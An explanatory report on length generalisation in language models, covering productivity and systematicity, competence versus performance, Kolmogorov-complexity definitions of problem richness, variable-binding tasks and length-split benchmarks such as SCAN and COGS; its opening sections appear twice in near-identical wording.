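# Length generalisation in language models: longer sequences and richer content

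## What does it mean for a language model to generalise to longer problems?

Suppose a researcher trains a language model to add pairs of numbers with at most five digits each, then tests it on twenty-digit numbers. If the model still gets the sums right, it has generalised in length, meaning that it has solved problems longer than any in its training. It could do this with the schoolbook method, which adds the digits column by column from right to left, carrying a one whenever a column's total is ten or more. The method doesn't depend on the number of columns, so a person who learns it on short sums can also do long ones, only more slowly. But a model might learn something else, for example a separate routine for each of the first five columns, and its answers on five-digit numbers alone wouldn't show which method it had learned.

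A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol such as a digit. Most are transformers, networks in which the processing at one position can draw directly on information from other positions. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once. Two twenty-digit numbers take up a tiny part of a modern context window, so a problem can fit in the window and still be too long for the model to solve. The training distribution is the mix of examples the model learns from. If these include five-digit sums, a test on new five-digit sums stays within the distribution. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ from the training examples in a chosen way, here in the number of digits. A model can answer straight away (direct prediction) or first write out intermediate steps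 (a chain of thought), such as the columns and carries of a sum.

Going from five-digit to twenty-digit sums lengthens the question, the answer and the work in between, but these need not grow together. Putting ten pages of irrelevant text before a five-digit sum increases only the input length. Asking for the result of 7 × 8 as a full sentence instead of two digits increases almost only the output length. Solution length, the total number of steps needed to reach the answer, can also grow alone. Suppose the task is to start from a whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, repeat until reaching 1, and then say whether the number of steps was odd or even. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps and starting from 27 takes 111, although both numbers have two digits and both answers are one word. (If the model writes a chain of thought, the extra steps lengthen its output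 too.) Each step needs the result of the previous one, so the reasoning depth, meaning the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before, is also 111 for 27. A hundred unrelated sums take far more steps than one sum, but their depth is no greater than that of the hardest among them.

Neural networks can learn to generalise to longer problems. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) lists earlier work in which recurrent and convolutional networks, both older designs than the transformer, generalised from small to large instances of addition, multiplication and mazes. To achieve this, the researchers used curricula (easy examples before hard ones), added noise and restarted training many times. Good performance on short examples doesn't seem to be enough to produce this ability.

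### From "infinite use of finite means" to longer sequences

Linguists have a related, much older idea called productivity, which is the ability to produce and understand unboundedly many expressions from finite parts. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky quoted Wilhelm von Humboldt's remark that a language "makes infinite use of finite means". According to Chomsky, earlier grammarians understood that language lets people express indefinitely many thoughts, but they lacked a technical device for describing how. That device, recursion, came from work on the foundations of mathematics and lets a rule apply to its own output. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) illustrate recursion with "It's raining", which can be extended to "She knows that it's raining", then to "He believes that she knows that it's raining",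 and so on without end.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), used such properties of language to argue against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a network of simple linked units. Alongside productivity they relied on systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts: someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In one of their arguments, a network represents the belief that John loves Mary as a set of features (John as agent, loving, Mary as patient). Adding the belief that Bill hates Sally gives the same set of features as the beliefs that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, because nothing in the set ties Mary to the loving. The network could use finer features, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, but then it would need roughly as many basic features as the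 language has sentences, whereas a system that builds sentences out of reusable parts needs far fewer. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe, or around 4 × 10¹⁷.

Tests of productivity have largely become tests of length. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, observe that many writers have redefined productivity as a capacity for unbounded inputs and outputs, which people now call length generalisation. It isn't obvious why productivity should be tested this way, since a speaker can keep meeting new sentences for a lifetime without any of them being longer than twenty words.

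One reason is that a vocabulary of V words allows at most Vⁿ strings of n words, an enormous but finite number, so there can be infinitely many strings only if n can grow. The other reason, which I suspect is the larger one, is the practical difficulty of certifying that an expression is new.

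## What does it mean for a language model to generalise to longer problems?

Suppose a researcher trains a language model to add pairs of numbers of at most five digits, then tests it on twenty-digit numbers. If the model still gets the sums right, it has generalised in length, meaning it has solved problems longer than any in its training. The schoolbook method would be enough for this. It adds the digits in each column from right to left, writes down the last digit of each result, and carries a one if the result is ten or more. The method works for any number of columns, so a person who learns it on short sums can also do long ones. But a model might learn something else that works just as well on short sums, such as a separate routine for each of the first five columns, and nobody could tell from its answers to five-digit sums which method it had learned.

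A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol such as a digit. Most are transformers, networks in which the processing at one position can draw directly on information from other positions. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once. A problem can fit in this window and still be too long for the model to solve. Two twenty-digit numbers, for example, take up only a tiny part of a modern context window. The training distribution is the mix of examples the model learns from. If those examples include five-digit sums, a test on new five-digit sums stays within the distribution. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ from the training examples in a chosen way, here in the number of digits. A model can answer straight away (direct prediction) or first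 write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought), such as the columns and carries of a sum.

Going from five-digit sums to twenty-digit sums lengthens the question, the answer and the work in between, but these need not grow together. Putting ten pages of irrelevant text before a five-digit sum increases only the input length. Asking for the result of 7 × 8 as a full sentence instead of two digits increases almost only the output length. Solution length, the total number of steps needed to reach the answer, can also grow alone. For example, a model might be asked whether a procedure takes an odd or even number of steps. The procedure starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. It takes 10 steps from 26 and 111 from 27, although both questions have the same number of digits and both answers are one word. If the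 model writes a chain of thought, the steps appear in its output, so output length grows too. Each step needs the result of the step before, so the reasoning depth, meaning the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before, is also 111 when starting from 27. A hundred unrelated sums take far more steps than one sum, but the depth is no greater than that of the longest among them.

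Neural networks can generalise in this way. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) lists earlier work in which recurrent and convolutional networks, both older designs than the transformer, went from small to large instances of addition, multiplication and mazes. To achieve this, the researchers used curricula (which order or grade the training examples), added noise and restarted training many times. The ability doesn't seem to follow automatically from good performance on short examples.

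### From "infinite use of finite means" to longer sequences

Linguists have a related and much older idea called productivity, which is the ability to produce and understand unboundedly many expressions from finite parts. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky quotes Wilhelm von Humboldt's remark that a language "makes infinite use of finite means". In Chomsky's account, earlier grammarians understood that language lets people express indefinitely many thoughts, but lacked a technical device for describing how. Work on the foundations of mathematics supplied one, recursion, in which a rule can apply to its own output. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, illustrate it by extending "It's raining" to "She knows that it's raining", then to "He believes that she knows that it's raining", and so on without limit.

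Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), used such properties of language to argue against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a network of simple linked units. They relied on productivity and on systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts: someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In one of their arguments, a network represents the belief that John loves Mary as a set of features: John as agent, loving, and Mary as patient. If the belief that Bill hates Sally is added, the combined set is the same one that would represent John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary, because nothing in it ties Mary to the loving. The network could use finer features, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, but then it would need roughly as many basic features as the language has sentences,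 which a system that builds sentences out of reusable parts would not. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe, or something like 4 × 10¹⁷.

Tests of productivity have largely become tests of length. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) observe that many writers have redefined productivity as a capacity for unbounded inputs and outputs, which people now call length generalisation. It isn't obvious why productivity should be tested this way, since a speaker can keep meeting new sentences for a lifetime even if none is longer than twenty words.

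Researchers test on longer problems partly because a vocabulary of V words gives at most Vⁿ strings of n words, so the number of possible expressions is infinite only if n can grow without limit. A practical reason probably matters more: it is hard to certify that an expression is new. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, define productivity as understanding complex expressions never met before, but choose not to test it. For many models the training data are secret, and where they are public they are too large to search for anything beyond exact matches. Testing on longer problems avoids this difficulty. If no training sum has more than five digits, every twenty-digit sum is new. Artificial languages make such tests especially easy. *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025) mentions two popular examples, strings of correctly nested brackets and strings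 of n *a*'s followed by n *b*'s, where the experimenter only has to increase n.

The narrowing has a cost, which is that no test is unbounded. SCAN, a well-known set of made-up commands with a length split (short examples in training, longer ones in the test), contains 20,910 commands in all. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, makes the cut explicit. Let A be a set of sentences on which the model does well, and let prodₙ(A) be every sentence that the grammar can build from the words in A with at most n applications of its rules. A model is then productive over A, to within a tolerance ε, if

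$$\max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{acc}(A) - \mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{prod}_n(A)\setminus A)\bigr) \le \varepsilon,$$

where acc is accuracy. In words, the model may lose at most ε when it moves from the old sentences to the new ones. Without the cap n the set could be infinite and nobody could run the test. The condition that the model does well on A matters too, since a model that guesses on everything loses nothing by moving to longer texts. Duneau's own experiments lengthen texts by stringing simple sentences together, so the texts grow while each sentence stays as easy as before.

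Researchers still study novelty at a fixed length. Some treat it as a weaker sense of productivity, and language models have done well on this for years. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training set. Other work treats it as systematicity, where the results are less favourable. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) re-examines a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained for systematic generalisation, and reports failures that did not require longer strings. The network handled one filling of the pattern "x surround y after z thrice" but failed on another, equally valid filling of the same three slots. Across 100 random strings in one grammar, it was perfect on 51, partly right on 24 and always wrong on 25.

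It is less clear how systematicity and productivity are related. Vegner and colleagues conjecture that it depends on how strong the systematicity is. In the weak form, taken from Robert Hadley's 1994 classification, a system handles new combinations only when every word is in a syntactic position it occupied in training. They argue that weak systematicity gives no productivity, because a sentence of unseen length must put some word in a new position. For example, the adder with five separate column routines can add any digits in those five columns but cannot add a sixth column. Strong systematicity, where a system also handles familiar words in positions they never occupied in training, would give full productivity.

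### Competence and performance

A model that fails on twenty-digit sums may still have learnt to add. Linguists have long allowed for the same possibility in people. Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of it in real situations, where memory is limited and attention wanders. Performance directly reflects competence only in an idealised speaker without these limitations.

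The standard example is centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another, as in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". Most people are lost by the second verb. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) sets out why linguists since the 1960s have blamed working memory rather than a grammatical limit on depth. Centre-embedded sentences are *hard*, whereas a real violation of grammar, such as "John ate apple the", is simply bad. A grammatical ban would not explain why the difficulty shows in reaction times and errors, grows with each level of embedding, and varies with details such as whether the innermost clause has a pronoun in place of a full noun.

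Griffiths and colleagues extend the defence to neural networks. They grant that many standard networks generalise poorly to long sequences, but point out that people also struggle with some long inputs, and suggest that similar arguments may apply to at least some of the networks' failures. They add that special positional encodings (which give a transformer the position of each token) and training on suitable families of formal languages have improved length generalisation considerably, which they call an existence proof that networks can be productive to an extensive degree. This is reasonable, but one network's ability to extend a rule after suitable training is little evidence of whether a different network that fails on long inputs has the rule and can't apply it.

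Others have suggested what might play the role of memory. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) draws on work by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, who list extra task demands, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the network as things that could hide a model's competence. But such a list can be used to excuse nearly any failure. Vegner and colleagues compare the problem to one in developmental psychology, where researchers cannot tell from a child's failure whether the child lacks a concept or merely didn't show it in that test. Success can also mislead. If the long sums in a test contain no carries, a model that never learnt to carry will pass.

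To show that a model learnt the rule but failed on longer problems because it ran out of some resource, a defender needs to name the resource and vary it while what the model has learnt stays fixed. More of the resource should then restore performance on the problems that the model failed. Performance should also decline with the load on the resource, and not start to decline just past the longest training example. If a model trained on numbers of up to five digits collapsed at six, with ample room to write out its work, that would look much more like a missing rule than running out of memory. Evidence from inside the network that it represents the rule would also help, and Vegner and colleagues think the question can't be settled without it.

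Ziv and colleagues doubt that language models can meet even the basic requirement, and see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change what current models do with centre embedding. There is now some evidence that it does. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a set of 360 sentences with one to six levels of embedding and 9,720 comprehension questions. Half the sentences describe plausible events, and half use the same syntax to describe odd ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. When three models from early 2025 answered without extended reasoning, their accuracy declined steadily from about 80% at one level to between 24% and 52% at six. The researchers then turned on extended thinking in one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so that it could write at length before answering. The table gives its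 accuracy on the hardest questions, which ask about chains of cause and effect.

| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hard questions | One level of embedding | Six levels |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible sentences, no thinking | 44.5% | 18.0% |
| Plausible sentences, with thinking | 73.3% | 58.8% |
| Implausible sentences, no thinking | 51.2% | 15.6% |
| Implausible sentences, with thinking | 58.3% | 60.8% |

On the implausible sentences, the gap between one level and six disappears when the model can write notes before answering, which is close to what the memory defence predicts. People can also work out who bit whom with pencil and paper, and this is a good part of why we credit them with the rule. This weakens the possible objection that a model writing notes is a different system from one answering at once, and that Ziv and colleagues had the latter in mind.

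The support is partial, though. Around 60% is far from mastery, and thinking sometimes did harm. When asked only how many entities a sentence contained, Claude and DeepSeek's reasoning model both found the right number and then reasoned further and rejected it. The DeepSeek comparison is also weaker evidence for the defence, because R1 had further training that V3 lacked, so the comparison does not hold fixed what the model has learnt. It would also be unwise to infer a human memory limit from the scores Madhusudan and colleagues collected. They had 24 volunteers, three to a sentence with six questions each, so every human score rests on 18 answers. On plausible sentences, the scores at levels one to four were 83%, 67%, 39% and 72%.

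### Strict and loose tests

CenterBench is also limited as a test of length generalisation because nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows how deeply embedded the sentences in the training data were. Deeply embedded sentences are rare in ordinary text, but the training data may still include some.

In a strict test, the experimenter knows the training lengths, usually from having trained the model, and can ensure that every test problem is longer. The five-digit adder and Duneau's experiments are examples. Outsiders can run only a loose test on commercial models, giving them problems of increasing size and measuring how accuracy changes. If accuracy falls, the test problems may be longer than any in training, which would be a failure of length generalisation proper. But training may instead have included too few problems of that size, or the model may have the right method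 but a small chance of error at each step, which makes mistakes more likely on longer problems. Steady accuracy is just as hard to interpret, because a commercial model that adds twenty-digit numbers perfectly may have been trained on thousands of them.

Loose tests are still useful to someone who wants to know whether a model can be trusted with a long calculation, because that person cares about the accuracy at that length and not much about where it came from. Strict tests also have a weakness, since they mostly use small models and artificial tasks. *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* argues that bracket strings and SCAN lack many properties of real languages, so results on them may reveal little about how a model would learn one. A common compromise is to take a model with general training and train it further on short examples of one task. The experimenter then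 knows the lengths in the further training but not those in the original data, so the test is strict only if the model is unlikely to have met the task before.

Loose tests also tend to be vague about what "size" means. Each extra level in CenterBench adds a clause with another noun and another verb. A six-level sentence is longer than a one-level sentence and has seven entities to keep apart instead of two, so the accuracy curve alone cannot show whether the length or the number of entities made the task hard for the models.

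## How does a longer sequence differ from richer content?

To find out whether length or the number of entities made the deeper CenterBench sentences hard, a researcher has to define what makes one problem richer than another of the same length. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2026) proposes an answer based on the complexity shift, a test in which problems need richer descriptions or more computation than any training problem. It defines reasoning ability as the extent to which a model keeps its accuracy across such a shift. The definitions below come from the October 2025 preprint, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the work in 2026.

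The length of a sequence and the richness of its content can vary independently. A string of repeated letters can be far longer than anything in training and still require no reasoning, while a short logic puzzle can require many steps of inference. Images can also become richer without becoming larger. A picture of a red cube on a plain background can have exactly the same number of pixels as a picture of three people at a table surrounded by books and food.

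### The shortest description of a problem

Samiei and colleagues make the idea precise with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how much information it takes to specify something. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints x and then stops. A string of a million *a*'s has a very short program, "print *a* a million times". A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole list, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short programs. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

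Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, since a program from one language can run in another with an interpreter in front of it. A more serious problem is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Trying all the shorter programs doesn't work because some of them never stop, and there is no general way to tell which. Compressing a file gives only an upper limit on its complexity, since a shorter description may exist.

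What Samiei and colleagues call representational complexity is simply K(x) for the input x:

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

where U is the computer, p is a program and |p| is its length. For computational complexity they use the conditional version, in which the program q receives the question x for free and has to produce the solution y:

$$K(y \mid x) = \min\{|q| : U(x,q) = y\}.$$

A test item is out of distribution if it exceeds the training maximum on either measure, that is, if

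$$K(x_{\text{test}}) > \max_{\text{train}} K(x) \quad\text{or}\quad K(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}) > \max_{\text{train}} K(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can compute these quantities, so experiments need proxies. For representational complexity, Samiei and colleagues suggest counting the objects, attributes and relations in a scene. For computational complexity, they count reasoning steps. On GSM8K, a set of elementary-school maths word problems, they count the arithmetic operations in the human-written solution. Olympiad problems rarely come with such tidy solutions, so there they count the tokens in the written solution.

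These counts depend on who wrote the solution. In one of their GSM8K examples, a worker earns $18 an hour, with time and a half after eight hours, and works ten hours a day for five days. The written solution reaches $990 in eight operations. Five are enough, because two hours of overtime earn as much as three ordinary hours, so the worker is paid the equivalent of 11 ordinary hours a day, or 55 in all, and 18 × 55 = 990. The number of steps in a written solution is therefore an upper limit on the number the problem needs, much as the length of a compressed file is an upper limit on K(x).

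### Do the definitions pick out the right problems?

K(x) is a poor measure of richness because it is highest for random strings. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, argues that it is best thought of as a measure of randomness, since coin tosses have the highest K(x) and are among the least organised things there are. A test designer could raise K(x) most quickly by pasting in random characters, so a two-digit sum followed by a page of gibberish would count as richer than a tightly built logic puzzle. The proxy, a count of objects and relations, works better than K(x) here because gibberish contains neither.

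One attempt to repair this, sophistication, splits a short description of a string into a part for its structure and a part for its noise, and counts only the structure. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proves that the most obvious way of adding a time limit to sophistication makes the structural part about the same size for every string, because an interpreter with a timer can always serve as the structure and everything else then counts as noise. The paper's own measure, epiplexity, avoids the problem by describing whole distributions of data for learners with limited computing power, so it does not assign a richness to a single test question.

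The repeated letters cause a smaller difficulty. As *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains, a string of n identical symbols has a complexity of about log n plus a constant, because the program has to contain n. Suppose the training strings have at most 1,000 *a*'s and a test string has 917,346. The test string's complexity is about ten bits higher, so it counts as a complexity shift under the strict inequality, although it was supposed to be the standard example of a string that doesn't. Changing the programming language could also alter the complexity by well over ten bits. The definition needs a margin, but it isn't clear how large.

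The trouble with K(y|x) goes deeper. One fixed program, the schoolbook method, adds numbers of any length. It follows that K(y|x) for a sum can never be much larger than that program, whether the numbers have twenty digits or twenty thousand, while the steps keep growing. The same is true of the halving-and-tripling procedure from the previous section, where a few lines of code cover both the 10 steps from 26 and the 111 steps from 27. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) gives the general rule:

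$$K(\text{output}) \le K(\text{input}) + K(\text{program}) + O(1),$$

where O(1) is a constant. The running time doesn't appear in it at all. Samiei and colleagues sometimes use "solution" for the whole worked procedure and not only the final answer, but this doesn't help, because the same short program could print its working as it went.

Short answers are a bigger problem for the formal definition. The procedure takes an odd number of steps from 27, so a very short program that ignores the question and prints "odd" is correct. Every puzzle with a one-word answer has such a program, so K(y|x) is small for the hardest of them as well as the easiest. On this reading, the formal definition misses short, hard puzzles, which were the other case the framework was meant to capture.

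### Measuring running time instead

What the step count tracks is running time. The two can differ enormously, since, as Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) point out, the shortest program for a string may take very long to run, while a program that simply contains the string and prints it is long but fast. Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, charges for both. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives a conditional form, which in the notation used here is

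$$Kt(y \mid x) = \min\{|q| + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil : U(x,q) = y \text{ in } t \text{ steps}\}.$$

*Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) gives a practical reason for counting time, since a very short program is not much use if it runs for a million years. Kt is also computable, unlike K. But Kt includes only the logarithm of the running time, so doubling the number of steps adds one bit, and going from 10 steps to 111 adds about three.

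Bennett's logical depth is closer to what a step count is meant to measure. It is roughly the time that the shortest or nearly shortest programs for an object take to run. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A sequence of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest description is roughly the sequence itself, which can be printed quickly. The second million digits of π may be deep, because they look random and the only short programs known for them are slow, but nobody has proved that they are. Bennett's later essay, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), extends the idea to pairs, so that y is deep relative to x if every nearly shortest program that computes y from x runs slowly. The essay also notes that padding a string with zeros or random digits hardly changes its depth, which makes depth attractive as a measure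 that ignores filler.

Neither measure solves the problem of the one-word answer, because a program that prints "odd" is both short and fast. The answer therefore has a low Kt and is shallow relative to any question. The solution is to consider many questions together, for example by putting the answers for the first million starting numbers into one string. A program that lists them is fast but may need close to a million bits. A program that carries out the procedure is short but has to run the computations, and even a trillion steps would add only about 40 bits to its Kt. If there is no shortcut, the string of answers is deep. Bennett uses the word "ambitious" for an input like 27, which contains no evidence of a long computation but sets one off that eventually stops.

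Another option is to forbid slow programs. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity as the best possible compression when decompression must finish within a set time. A transformer that has to answer directly faces a similar limit, because the input length fixes how much computation it can do before its first output token. If the short general method takes too long, only a longer program, such as one containing a large table of answers, will meet the limit.

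In practice, experimenters simply choose a method that works for every problem in a family and count the steps it takes on each one. The count depends on both the problem and the method, so a better method can lower it, as with the overtime question.

### How rich can a short problem be?

A program can print any string by containing it, so an input x of n bits has a Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of at most about n. Length also limits more ordinary measures of richness. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels cannot show more than 10,000 separate objects, and a story of 200 words cannot name more than 200 characters. Unlimited richness therefore needs unlimited length, but a text can grow forever without becoming much richer if it repeats itself.

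Richness and length are not independent in general, but they can be varied separately over a limited range. An experimenter can raise richness at a fixed length as long as there is filler, repetition, empty background or something similar to replace. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) does this with pictures of mazes. A larger map may hold the same maze as a smaller one, surrounded by empty cells or holes, so map size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The researchers also keep the map at 10 by 10 cells and build test sets in which the shortest path uses three or four different directions, or makes between five and eight turns. This does not fully separate richness from length, because a path with eight turns has at least nine moves.

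Separating length from content is harder in ordinary prose. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) grades short narratives by the number of objects, locations and movements in them. The easiest level has one object in one place. The third has two objects across three places, and the fifth has four objects across four. Higher levels add both objects to tell apart and movements to track, so a fall in accuracy from the first level to the fifth could come from either. Describing the extra events also normally makes the narrative longer.

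### Do extra steps count as length or as complexity?

Researchers agree that a longer input is a matter of length, but they label extra steps differently. *The Imitation Game* (2025) defines length generalisation as handling input sequences longer than those seen before. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, count both text length and reasoning length as "length". *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) uses the term to mean extending reasoning past the sequence lengths in the training data. Samiei and colleagues treat extra steps as a form of complexity.

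An experiment in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows how little the label depends on what changes. The researchers trained transformers on chains of 12 items in which the answer was at most four steps away, then tested them on chains of 12 in which it could be up to 11 steps away. The models generalised. Only the number of required steps had grown. The paper calls the new examples "more complex", whereas Zhao and colleagues would presumably have called them longer. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), which studies deductive puzzles, describes generalisation to larger "difficulties".

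*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) merges length and complexity in its definition of length generalisation. A learning algorithm achieves length generalisation if, once the training problems reach some minimum "complexity" and there are enough of them, the resulting model has a low error on problems of arbitrarily large complexity n. Experimenters can choose what n measures, so two results that satisfy the definition may concern quite different abilities.

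In the rest of this report, extra solution steps count as length, because a problem can need more steps without containing anything new, and the steps become tokens in the sequence when a model writes a chain of thought. The three quantities to distinguish are input length in tokens, solution length in steps of a stated method, and richness, which is the number of distinct entities, relations, rules or interacting structures in the problem.

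Length generalisation covers both longer inputs and longer solutions. "Complexity shift" is used here in Samiei and colleagues' broader sense, which includes richer content and extra computation. The term is useful mainly for tests that don't separate the two.

The length of a solution and the仿depth of its nesting can affect accuracy differently. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) splits one set of expressions in two ways. One split uses the number of tokens in the full record of the calculation, with training examples below 595 tokens. The other uses how deeply calls are nested, with a threshold of 10. An ordinary chain of thought lost accuracy sharply as the record grew longer and more steadily as the nesting grew deeper. A recursive model, which treats each nested call as a separate subproblem, stayed accurate at greater depths and on most of the longer records.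 Its accuracy declined only in the longest group, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

It also matters how much of the solution the model has to work from at once. In the Sudoku experiments of *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the model reasons in segments and summarises its progress between them. The segments in the test are about as long as those in training, but the total amount of reasoning, and so the solution length, varies by orders of magnitude. The researchers regard this as fundamentally different from length generalisation, and simpler. This is a good reason to report both segment length and solution length.

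### One family of problems, changed one part at a time

Small programs that assign values to variables make it possible to change these quantities separately. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used such programs, with lines like "b = a" and a final line asking for the value of one variable. The following example adds some arithmetic:

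```
a = 2
b = a + 3
c = b + 3
d = c + 3
e = d + 3
f = e + 3
g = f + 3
d = ?
```

The input has 36 symbols, counting every letter, number and sign as one. Solving it line by line takes three arithmetic steps, which give b = 5, c = 8 and d = 11. The last three assignments don't affect the answer.

Adding ten copies of the line "it rained a lot today" increases only the input length, by 50 words. Asking for g instead of d increases only the solution length. It changes one letter of the input and doubles the number of steps. Changing the line for c to "c = b × 3" and the line for d to "d = c − 3" increases the number of interacting rules. Finding d still takes three steps, but they now use three different operations, and their order matters. Multiplying and then subtracting gives 12, while the reverse order would give 6.

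Richness can also mean more entities. Replacing the ten sentences about rain in the filler version with ten assignments to new variables, such as "h = a + 3", keeps the length the same, because each assignment also has five symbols.

| Version | Input length (symbols) | Solution length (steps) | Variables | Kinds of operation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 |
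| Ten lines of filler added | 86 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 |
| Question asks for g | 36 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| Two operations changed | 36 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Filler replaced by new variables | 86 | 3 | 17 | 1 | 11 |

K(x) would rank these versions oddly. Ten copies of one sentence add few bits beyond the sentence itself, but ten lines of equally irrelevant random letters would add far more. Changing two plus signs adds very few bits, although it is the only change in the table that introduces new rules. K(y|x) is no better for ranking them, because one small interpreter can compute y from x in every row.

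Program length is still a partly useful measure if it refers to a method for the whole family of problems and not to a single answer. A solver for programs that only add doesn't need code for multiplication, so it has to become longer to handle the fourth row. For the third row, the same solver just runs for longer. The length of the general solver then reflects the variety of rules, and its running time reflects the number of steps. This works only when the rules are built into the solver. If the question includes an explanation of a new operation, a general interpreter can use it to carry out the operation without extra code.

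The number of steps in the table also depends on the method. Because every line of the original program adds three, a model could count the lines and multiply, and so find g almost as quickly as d. Mixing the operations blocks this shortcut, so it might make the problem longer for a model that had found it, even though the line-by-line count stays at three. A careful experiment would use a different number on each line and shuffle the variable names, since otherwise the model could work out how many steps away a variable is from its letter's position in the alphabet.

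Published versions of the task often change several things at once. In *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (2025), the settings are the number of chains and the number of "hops" in each chain. The number of variables is the product of the two, so adding hops also adds variables. The answer grows too, because the model has to list every variable with a given value. The variable task in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) is closer to the fourth row of the table, because the update of one variable may depend on the value of another. The paper's companion task follows a single coin through a series of operations, and a longer problem only adds more operations.

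Wu and colleagues kept the length fixed. Each of their programs has 17 lines, consisting of 16 four-token assignments and a question. Reaching the answer takes between one and four steps, and the remaining lines form irrelevant chains, some of which branch off from the relevant one. A longer relevant chain leaves fewer lines for distractors, a small-scale example of how a fixed length limits the richness of the content. Chains of all four lengths appeared in both training and test, so the experiment measures how a transformer learns to follow references rather than length generalisation.

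Plotting accuracy against the number of steps can be misleading. Early in training, the model reached 56% accuracy largely by giving the number on the first or second line of the program. At that stage it did better on longer chains, which needed more steps, because the procedure that generated the programs tended to place their starting numbers near the top. The model later learned to follow the chains themselves, and its accuracy then exceeded 99.9%.

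## How well do models handle sequences longer than those they were trained on?

To build a length split, a researcher picks a measure of length and a cut-off between training and test. The measure could be the number of words in the input, the number of symbols in the correct output, the number of operations or the depth of nesting. Researchers usually train the same kind of model on a random split too, with short and long examples on both sides. High accuracy on the random split shows that the model can learn the task, which makes a low score on the length split easier to interpret.

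Three datasets made these splits popular. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, where a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) introduced PCFG SET, where the input describes how to edit a string. For example, "repeat A B C" should give "A B C A B C". In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) had networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. In all three cases the researchers trained small networks from scratch, so these are strict tests. The table gives the best scores, counting an output as correct only if every symbol is right. LSTMs and GRUs are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time.

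| Dataset | Training limit | Length test | Best score, random split | Best score, length split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 22 actions | 24 to 48 actions | 99.8% (LSTM) | 20.8% (GRU) |
| PCFG SET | 8 operations | 9 to 35 operations | 92% (transformer) | 50% (transformer) |
| COGS | 2 levels of nesting | 3 to 12 levels | 96–99% (all networks) | about 1% (LSTM) |

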